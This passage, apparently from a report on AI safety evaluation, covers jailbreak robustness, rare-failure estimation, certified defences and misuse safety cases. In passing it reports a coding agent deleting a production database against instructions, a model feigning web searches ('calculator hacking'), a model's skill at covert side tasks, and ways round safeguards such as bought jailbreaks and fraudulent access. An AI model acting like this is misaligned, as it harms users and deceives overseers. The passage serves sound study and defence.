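Here each z is the model's result on one benchmark, rescaled so that results on different benchmarks are comparable. Principal component analysis sets the weights w so that the combined score captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Ren and colleagues then calculated the correlation between this score and the models' results on each safety benchmark.

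A correlation near 1 means that models rank in almost the same order on the safety benchmark as on the capability score. A developer could then improve its safety result just by training a more capable model, and present the capability gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing. They found high correlations for many safety benchmarks and recommended that researchers focus on measures that do not improve automatically with capability.

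The argument holds for fixed tests that require knowledge or careful reading, since a more capable model will usually do better on them. Cisco notes that published analyses found that many safety benchmarks are more closely related to capability than to safety. Fixed tests can also make very different products look similar. *A Safety Report* lists safe-response rates on standard benchmarks of 91.59% for GPT-5.2 and 88.06% for Gemini 3 Pro. A few months later, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Google's next version and none in OpenAI's newer models.

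Results from deliberate attacks fit the argument less well. The Grok and Gemini results varied by subject within the same model, so general capability alone cannot explain them. The top two models in Arena's test did not rank in order of capability. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which scores resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections, gives the older GPT-5.4 93.21 and Claude Fable 5.1 92.30. Both models are in the leaderboard's top ten, where scores are close, so this pair is weak evidence by itself.

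A low correlation with capability does not make a test good, since random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. A useful test can still have a high correlation. If the richest developers build the most capable models and also spend the most on safeguards, even a perfectly accurate measure of robustness would rise with capability. To separate the effects of capability and safeguards, researchers need to change one while holding the other fixed, as in the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

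The difficulty affects the most direct attempt to compare safety with capability. On 1 December 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index and plotted it against its index of general intelligence. The Safety Index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests that it answers (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The refusal rate counts for more. If it had a weight of two-thirds in an arithmetic average, a model that refused everything would score 67%, while one that handled 90% of each kind of request correctly would score 90%. The index therefore penalises excessive refusal, which FAR.AI's cost measure does not.

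The Artificial Analysis index uses five sets of tests, one of which checks whether models still refuse when common jailbreak techniques are used, but its score is still an average over a fixed set. Artificial Analysis also limited the index to harms that almost everyone condemns, to avoid cases where people disagree about the right answer, but an attacker may prefer requests that look legitimate.

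If more intelligent models tend to score higher on the plot, there are at least three possible causes. Capability itself might help models recognise harmful requests, or the developers of the strongest models might invest more in safeguards. The testing method could also produce the pattern. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open models itself without separate safety filters. This is realistic, because an attacker could do the same. But the strongest models are closed, so the most intelligent models also tend to have filters. A fairer test of the effect of capability would compare open and closed models separately, and preferably compare models from the same developer.

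Safeguards therefore appear to affect robustness more than capability does. Changing the subject or the filters changed robustness enormously even when capability stayed fixed. When capability rose, robustness sometimes improved, sometimes stayed the same and sometimes got worse. Capability can still contribute indirectly, as it did in Anthropic's larger filter models.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

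Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also offered Claude Mythos, a version without the same safeguards, privately to trusted organisations. On 12 June, the US government responded to a jailbreak by barring people who were not US citizens from using either model. Anthropic could not tell citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone.

The government said it acted on national security grounds because of the models' cybersecurity abilities. According to the Center for AI Safety, the decision reportedly came after Amazon found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's safeguards were supposed to prevent this.

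Anthropic did not deny that the jailbreak worked. It called the jailbreak "narrow" and said that it gave no more help with malicious activity than other publicly available models did. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used another model for the same purpose. But this was the company's own assessment of its own product, and a success rate could not have settled the matter. The disagreement was about how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do:

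Added danger = what the jailbroken model makes possible − what the attacker could do with the best model already available

Both terms can change. A jailbreak in the most capable model becomes less serious as other models catch up. The second term also depends on how easily other models break. FAR.AI stresses in its announcement that attackers can move from one model to another, so the weakest safeguards partly determine how much protection the strongest ones provide. In July, finding a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost about $206 by the stricter estimate. Breaking Fable 5 would have added little danger for tasks that Grok could do equally well, but a lot for tasks that only Fable 5 could do.

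The inclusion of Mythos suggests that the government had concerns beyond the jailbreak. Nobody needs to jailbreak a model without safeguards, so restricting Mythos makes sense only if the government was worried about the model's abilities themselves or about who had been given access to them.

On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The company said it had worked with the government on a system that detects and blocks jailbreak attempts with high accuracy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, reportedly because of similar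 cybersecurity concerns.

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks after its return, so its results describe the repaired version. They do not confirm that the repair worked, because a jailbreak as narrow as the one Anthropic described would probably have fallen short of FAR.AI's 75% threshold even in June. The two findings are compatible because a model can have no known universal jailbreak and still have a specific weakness that a government considers serious.

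Anthropic responded to the dispute by calling for a shared industry framework to rate the severity of jailbreaks, with the same standards for every developer. Existing measures provide only part of what such a rating needs. FAR.AI measures how many requests a jailbreak works on and what it costs to find, but Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. To judge how much they would help, testers would have to give the same harmful task to the jailbroken model and to the best alternatives and compare the results. They would have to repeat the comparison as new models appeared, because a jailbreak that adds little beyond the alternatives one month could have added a great deal the month before.

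## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations and found no universal jailbreak, but up to about 3 in 1,000 of all combinations could still have worked. The same calculation applies to any test that finds no failures, including tests of ordinary use without an attacker.

### What a clean result rules out

As with repeated jailbreak attempts, n independent trials that each fail with probability p produce no failures with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

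(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. The table applies it to a system that people use ten million times a day:

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day within that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
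| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The true number of failures may be zero, so the last column is not a forecast. But a developer who wants to rule out more than one failure a day would need 30 million trials with no failures.

Many tests support a weaker bound than this. If the 1,000 trials are ten runs of each of 100 prompts, the tester has sampled only 100 prompts, and up to 3% of all prompts might fail every time. Judge errors also weaken the bound. FAR.AI's judge missed about 24% of real successes, and that miss rate would raise the bound for 1,000 trials from 0.3% to about 0.4%.

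A bigger limitation is that the bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. Suppose that some inputs always cause a failure and the rest never do. If usage changes after the test, but no input becomes more than w times as common as it was in the test, then

New failure rate ≤ w × 3/n

With 1,000 clean trials, this limit reaches 100% once w is about 333, and the test then rules out nothing. An attacker who finds a failing prompt that ordinary users would type once in a trillion conversations can send it every time, which makes w a trillion. A clean random test is therefore evidence about ordinary use but almost no evidence about worst-case robustness.

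### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A test that finds no failures does not distinguish a model that nearly gave a harmful answer from one that was nowhere near doing so. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and examine how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries.

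They first convert each probability p to a score:

Score = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

Highest score among n queries ≈ c + s × log n

Jones and colleagues fit c and s to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. In terms of the original probabilities, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third at each step:

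| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |

In this example, no query in the test would have produced a visible failure, but the forecast for a million queries includes one that produces a failure about once in 15 attempts. The same line gives the chance of at least one failure when each query gets a single answer. That chance can be high even if no query is very risky, because small risks add up over many queries.

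Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the test sizes they tried, from 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% were.

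The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method erred on the safe side more often than not, underestimating the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it in 72% of cases.

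Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that in a single step, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. The forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5 of the measured values on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether some query would work more than half the time.

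The method assumes that the ten highest-scoring test queries come from the same tail as the worst query in deployment. A sample can be too small to reach that tail, and a line fitted to only ten points is noisy. If a failure needs an unusual trigger that no test query resembles, the ten highest scores will not reflect it. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. They checked forecasts over at most about three orders of magnitude, so a forecast for billions of queries is untested. The rule of three needs no assumption about the tail but gives only an upper limit, so this method's estimate is more useful if that assumption is right.

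### Measuring very small probabilities

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a simpler problem for which they could find the right answers. They estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token is one particular token when inputs are drawn from a specified distribution, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. Their models had one, two or four layers, tiny by current standards. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Ordinary sampling would usually not find the chosen token in that many runs.

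One family of methods is importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a different distribution q, under which the rare output is common, and corrects for having done so:

Estimate = average of p(x)/q(x) × f(x), with x drawn from q

Here p(x) is the input's original probability, and f(x) is 1 if the rare output appears and 0 otherwise. Suppose inputs that cause the output have a total probability of one in 100 million under p, and q makes each of them a million times more likely, for a total of one in 100. A run of 65,536 draws from q then contains about 655 hits. Each hit is weighted by one millionth, so the estimate is about one in 100 million, which is correct. Wu and Hilton build q by following the gradient of the model's output towards the chosen token, and one of their versions adapts the GCG jailbreak attack.

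The other family, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability of failure without searching for a failing input. The tester records the model's internal activity on random inputs and calculates how often that activity would produce the rare output if it followed a simple statistical pattern. In the better of the two versions, the tester splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into as many as 4.3 billion artificial ones. The calculation is valid only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

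Importance sampling gave better estimates in these tests, and both families beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a need for the second family because importance sampling, like red-teaming, fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the failure. Their extreme example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. It is easy to estimate that the probability of a chosen 256-bit output is about 1 in 2^256, even though nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.

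The comparison made all the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester would not know. Without an adjustment, importance sampling often returns exactly zero for the rarest outputs, while the pairing method tends to estimate too high. Parulekar and Liu propose reaching the rare event in stages. At each stage, the tester keeps the cases closest to failure and generates more like them. If a tenth of the cases pass each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1^6, or one in a million.

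On small models with one and four layers, their method was more accurate than the pairing method when over- and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, the pairing method could do better because it tends to overestimate, which is the preferable error when a failure would be catastrophic.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the staged approach to two full-sized commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method needs only the models' answers, and as few as 200 of them. On these two models, Eshra and colleagues measured answers that ran far too long, a failure that wastes computing but is not dangerous. To get a distribution they could calculate with, they turned random numbers into strings of tokens, which probably look little like anything a user would type.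 They therefore warn against reading their results as rates in real use. The estimates also changed substantially when they built the prompts from a different model's vocabulary.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring real harm. It fixes the request and estimates how often the model's randomly varying answers are harmful, whereas Jones and colleagues mostly had to use the probability of a fixed sentence as a substitute. The method alters the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, samples answers from this unsafe copy, and applies the same correction as above. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, for which ordinary sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many samples. It requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on closed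 models.

Their comparison with brute-force sampling also showed that testing one answer per request can miss many failures. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 requests when it answered each once with its most likely text. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The automated judge may have wrongly labeled some of these answers harmful, since it had 10,000 chances to make that mistake on each request.

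Rewording is more worrying for anyone forecasting failures in deployment. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to attack the target. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's rate of harmful answers rose from about one in a million samples to 19% with the riskiest wording. They then used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the highest risk among the other 70%. But they split the requests at random, so almost every "unseen" request was a rewording of one already in the sample. Requests on new subjects would be a harder test.

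### What a proof can guarantee

An estimate can be wrong about inputs that nobody sampled, but if a set of inputs is simple enough to reason about, a proof can cover all of them, including the ones an attacker would choose.

For images, the best-known method is randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and gives the picture whichever label the classifier assigns most often. Let r be the share of noisy copies that get this label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the label stays the same under any change shorter than

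Certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(r)

where Φ⁻¹ again turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the individual colour values, which run from 0 to 1.

The proof works because a change of length R shifts the noisy copies by only R/σ standard deviations. The shift does the most damage when the boundary between labels is flat and at right angles to the change. Even then, r falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(r) − R/σ), which stays above one half as long as R is below the certified radius. If σ is 0.5 and 84% of the copies agree, Φ⁻¹(r) is about 1 and the radius is about 0.5.

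With this method, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of ImageNet photographs at a small radius of 0.5. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each by a third of a step on the 255-step scale. The common threat model that allows 8 steps per value permits changes about 24 times as long. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong because the defender estimates r from a finite number of noisy copies, so *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes the guarantee as probabilistic. Researchers have extended the method to changes of other shapes, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), but a rotated photograph or a new photograph of the same object can still be far outside the certified region.

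Text needs a different approach because an attacker can add a whole sentence. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure called erase-and-check, which uses an ordinary filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. The procedure runs the filter on the full prompt, then removes up to d tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each removal. If the filter flags any of these versions as harmful, the procedure blocks the prompt.

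Suppose an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request P. One of the shortened versions the procedure checks is then exactly P, so if the filter flags P by itself, the procedure must block P with any such ending. The guaranteed detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, which the researchers could measure without running any attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter and d = 20, the procedure certifiably detected 92% of a standard set of harmful requests and let through 97% of safe ones.

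This is a worst-case guarantee, but only for one kind of change. If the attacker rewords, translates or disguises the request, erasing won't recover a version that the filter is known to flag. The guarantee doesn't cover the rewordings that Angell and colleagues tried, or an ending of 21 tokens. The 92% is an average over a fixed set of requests, so the proof extends the filter's average-case score to a set of attacks but cannot improve on it.

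Covering more kinds of change quickly becomes too expensive. For a prompt of 100 tokens and d = 20, the procedure needs:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | up to about 2,000 |
| Scattered anywhere | more than 10^20 |

Extra checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each of 21 checks independently flagged 1% of safe text, the procedure would block about 19% of safe prompts. Kumar and colleagues trained a second filter on shortened versions of safe prompts, which reduced this problem. They also offer faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts, but those have no guarantee.

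### Failures nobody provoked

An AI system can also do serious damage without an attacker. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a customer's production database despite instructions not to. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason to measure reliability separately from average success. The Princeton team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over the 24 months up to mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers also tested the models with reworded instructions, tool failures and changed data formats.

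One of their measures is how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at the same task. If p is the share of runs that succeed,

Consistency = (2p − 1)²

averaged over tasks. An agent that always completes 90% of the tasks and never completes the rest has a consistency of 1. Another agent, with a 90% chance of success on every task, has the same average score but a consistency of 0.64, and it completes all five runs of a task only 59% of the time. The first agent's user can learn which tasks to avoid, whereas the second agent's user never knows when it will fail.

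Over the two years, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models handled broken tools well but did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions. But newer models broke the customer-service rules much less often, and their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely.

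The formula may explain part of the flat trend in consistency. An agent that never completes a hard task scores a perfect 1 on it, while a better agent that completes it half the time scores 0. Progress on hard tasks can therefore look like a loss of consistency. The poor results with reworded instructions are harder to explain this way, because the researchers measured them as a share of each model's normal accuracy.

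Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, so their results concern ordinary variation rather than the worst case. They also kept rule-breaking out of the overall reliability score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Their tests were too small to detect very rare catastrophes. By the rule of three, a violation that never appeared in their 130 runs (five runs of 26 tasks) could still occur in about 2.3% of runs. The rate could be higher because the runs repeat the same tasks. They cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same rule, showing this through flying alone would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe.

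In 2026, a rare failure in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still occurred many times in total. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. Users had not asked for this or tried to cause it. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, so the researchers knew to look for it.

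To predict how often a new model would misbehave, researchers took real conversations with an older model, removed the older model's last reply from each, and had the new model write a replacement. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies. The rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Over ten million replies, that would mean 3,520 cases instead of the predicted 170. Even at that higher rate, a random test of 1,000 replies would have had a 70% chance of finding none.

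The error seems to have occurred mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the working environment closely enough. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy, their largest error for any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. Most of their other forecasts were much more accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold across several models. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least half.

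OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, similar to importance sampling. But they note that this would still miss failures caused by a new model's new abilities if people never used the old model in ways that would trigger them.

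## What a worst-case safety claim has to show

Before releasing a model, a developer has to turn test results like these into a claim about risk, such as "this model will not materially help a novice build a biological weapon". The usual way to support such a claim is a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes a British defence standard under which a safety case covers a system only "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for a chatbot behind a company's filters therefore doesn't cover the same model on a user's own computer.

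### Two routes to the same claim

Google DeepMind describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the capability to give dangerous help. In a mitigation-based case, the developer accepts that the model has this capability but argues that safeguards keep people from using it.

Testers have to look for a maximum in the one case and a minimum in the other:

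Capability = max help a novice can get, over every elicitation method

Protection = min cost of getting that help, over every attack

Nobody can try every method, so testers may underestimate the model's maximum capability or miss the cheapest attack. Both errors make the model look safer than it is. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of laboratory-planning tasks when asked plainly, 45% with a search tool and 70% after extra training. A tester who only asks plainly will report 20% as the maximum. If attacks costing $50,000, $8,000 and $300 all get past the safeguards, a tester who misses the cheapest will report $8,000 as the minimum cost of an attack.

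Developers have a commercial reason to draw out a model's best performance on an ordinary benchmark, because a careless test makes the product look worse. A careless safety test makes the model look safer, so someone has to check how hard the testers tried.

Capability tests also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, since a low score could otherwise reflect refusals rather than inability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes a "helpful-only" version for this purpose. The public model, Claude Fable 5.1, and the restricted one, Claude Mythos 5.1, share the same weights. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying capability and Fable 5.1 to measure the behavior the public would see.

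Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It also judged that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The safety claim about novices therefore can't rest on the model's inability to help them, and Fable 5.1 has to rely on its safeguards. Anthropic still relies on inability for the claim about new weapons.

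OpenAI treated a GPT-5 model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, meaning that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm, without definitive evidence that it could. OpenAI therefore gave up arguing that the model was safe because it was unable to give such help. This is a sensible response to weak elicitation, since a company's tests might miss a capability that somebody outside the company later finds with a better method.

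Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 show how hard an inability case is to judge. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from exercises in which teams used the model on expert-level biological and chemical problems. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had significant trouble with the product and its tools, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model's capability, so better tools might have produced better reports. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model has not reached CB-2, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have changed Anthropic's conclusion.

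### The safeguards argument, step by step

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write out the whole argument for a hypothetical developer. The developer wants to show that an AI assistant adds less than some threshold T of expected harm, measured for instance in deaths a year. This follows from three claims:

- The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular pathway.
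- While the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its own procedures, the risk from that pathway stays below T.
- The safeguards stay in place and keep working for as long as people can use the assistant.

Most of the work goes into supporting the middle claim. The test requests have to represent what a novice would need, and the safeguards under test can't be stronger than the real ones. The red-teamers have to be more capable than the novices they stand in for. The developer must also forecast the risk a month ahead and correct any dangerous rise within that month.

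The model also has to behave the same way in tests as in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues considered this a fairly safe assumption, partly because language models seemed unable to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. A developer would now need new evidence for it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, though it saw no case of the model deliberately underperforming in its monitoring.

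For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the hours spent getting past the safeguards. The developer doesn't enforce account bans, because constant bans would leave the red-teamers little time to look for jailbreaks. Instead, it adds the time they would have spent replacing banned accounts. If a red-teamer would have lost 12 accounts and a replacement takes five hours to set up, the developer adds 60 hours.

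An "uplift model" then converts hours into risk:

Risk = a × D × average of p(T)

Here, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, T is the time an attacker is willing to spend, and p(T) is the chance of success after spending that time. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

Safeguards enter the model as a delay. Let Q be the number of useful requests a novice makes per day, and E(r) the total time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Then

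p with safeguards, after time r/Q + E(r) = p without safeguards, after time r/Q

Suppose a novice using a model without safeguards makes 10 requests a day and has a 5% chance of success after 300 requests, or 30 days. If getting those requests past safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice reaches that 5% chance only after 90 days. Many novices would give up before then. Safeguards can therefore prevent a good deal of harm even if a patient attacker can always break them.

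The model needs two corrections before anyone uses it. The printed formula for risk with no assistant uses the success curve of the unguarded assistant. This must be a misprint, because the calculated uplift could then never be above zero. The model also implies that a novice facing perfect safeguards has no chance of success, which is worse than having no assistant. In practice, a novice who got no help from the assistant would go back to textbooks, so the curve with safeguards should never fall below the curve with no assistant. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false but can be made conservative.

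The main use of a safety case is to connect a test result to a decision. A jailbreak success rate, such as Gray Swan's for GPT-6.2 Astra, isn't enough on its own for OpenAI to decide whether to release the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one way to choose a threshold for such figures.

The AI Security Institute's general guidance, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, is less mathematical. A developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and who might attempt it, then lists the safeguards, which may block harmful behaviour, keep dangerous users out, or maintain the other protections over time. Next, the developer gathers evidence of how well they work, preferably with outsiders collecting or checking it. The developer then plans regular reassessment and finally decides whether the evidence and the plan are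 good enough.

### Where a safeguards claim can fail

How hard the claim is to prove depends on the threat model. Clymer and colleagues assume a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, whose attempt takes more than two weeks. This favours the defender, because a slow project that needs many answers gives the developer time to notice. They concede that their method works poorly when a few requests are enough to do serious harm, as might happen with malicious code. The claim is also harder to prove when there are many routes to harm, since the test requests can't represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the requests that look most innocent, assuming that an attacker who can't get those answered won't get the others answered either.

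Even a safety claim limited to a novice's budget is hard to support. FAR.AI's lower bound of about $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is less than half what this novice could spend. A novice can also pay for other people's skill. Clymer and colleagues let their red-teamers search black markets for jailbreaks, and their hypothetical developer buys jailbreaks there if a novice could afford them.

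The red-teamers must adapt to the safeguards and want to break them. In the example, contractors own no shares in the developer, earn a bonus for breaking the safeguards, and lose their place if they do much worse than their colleagues.

None of this testing helps if the safeguards don't run on some users' chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. The 133 million figure counts all such chats, not just harmful ones. Still, a contractor would not have needed a jailbreak to get past the filters. In the example safety case, the evidence that safeguards stay in place is the developer's commitments and the judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove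 them, neither of which would have revealed a gap left by the developer itself.

Access for trusted users gives attackers another route. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can apply to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards, for biomedical research or cybersecurity. An attacker who passes the vetting by deception gets the same access. The system is therefore only as hard to break as its easiest route, which may be a false application or a stolen account rather than a jailbreak.

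The developer also has to know how much an attacker gains from one jailbreak. Suppose an attacker wants answers to 300 requests and can jailbreak each one separately in 20 minutes, for a total of 100 hours. If a universal jailbreak that works on all of them takes 150 hours to find, a test that looked only for universal jailbreaks would overstate the time an attacker needs by 50%. A universal jailbreak is still more dangerous once somebody shares it, because the next attacker can get all 300 answers almost immediately.

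Finally, a worst-case safety claim needs conditions that trigger a new test. The AI Security Institute lists new agent software, new ways to elicit capabilities and new ways around safeguards as reasons to test again. Changes by the developer matter as much. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak in biology, but it tested the model in July, so its finding applies to the older filters. Anthropic still blocked work such as virology and toxicology, and the change may have removed only false alarms, but showing that would take a new test.

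A repair also needs testing. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned in July, its new filter blocked the jailbreak behind the government's restrictions in more than 99% of cases. This result covers one known technique and doesn't show how well the filter would withstand an adaptive attack.

### From attackers to expected harm

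A simpler version of the uplift model, in money instead of time, shows how the parts combine. All the numbers in this example are invented:

- 200 novices a year seriously try to build a weapon with the model's help.
- Each is willing to spend $2,000 on getting past the safeguards.
- Finding a jailbreak that unlocks the help costs $20,000 on average.
- The help raises a novice's chance of success by one percentage point.

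If the search is a matter of luck, like drawing random combinations until one works, an attacker with budget B and average cost C finds a jailbreak with probability 1 − e^(−B/C). Here B/C is 0.1, so the probability is 9.5%, and about 19 of the 200 novices get through. The expected number of extra successful attacks is

200 × 0.095 × 0.01 = 0.19 a year

or about one every five years. With no safeguards, it would be 200 × 0.01, or two a year. The safeguards prevent roughly nine-tenths of the harm, but whether that is enough depends on the damage. If an average success killed 10,000 people, the remaining risk would be 1,900 expected deaths a year.

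The next table varies one input at a time:

| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 200 | 50 to 800 | 0.05 to 0.76 |
| Budget of each | $2,000 | $500 to $8,000 | 0.05 to 0.66 |
| Average cost of a break | $20,000 | $200,000 to $200 | 0.02 to 2.0 |
| Added chance of success | 1 point | 0.25 to 4 points | 0.05 to 0.76 |

Varying the cost of a break across its range changes the result a hundredfold, compared with 13-fold to 16-fold for the other inputs, mainly because the range for cost is wider. Near the starting values, doubling the number of attackers, the budget or the added chance of success roughly doubles the harm, and so does halving the cost of a break. The wide range for cost is reasonable, since FAR.AI's estimates for four models differed by more than a hundredfold. But experts who thought the added chance of success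 could be anywhere from 0.01 to 10 percentage points would get a thousandfold range from that input alone. They would learn more from studying how much the model helps novices than from another round of red-teaming.

The number of attackers is also hard to estimate. Anthropic (2026) reports disrupting biological misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, but detected cases give only a minimum.

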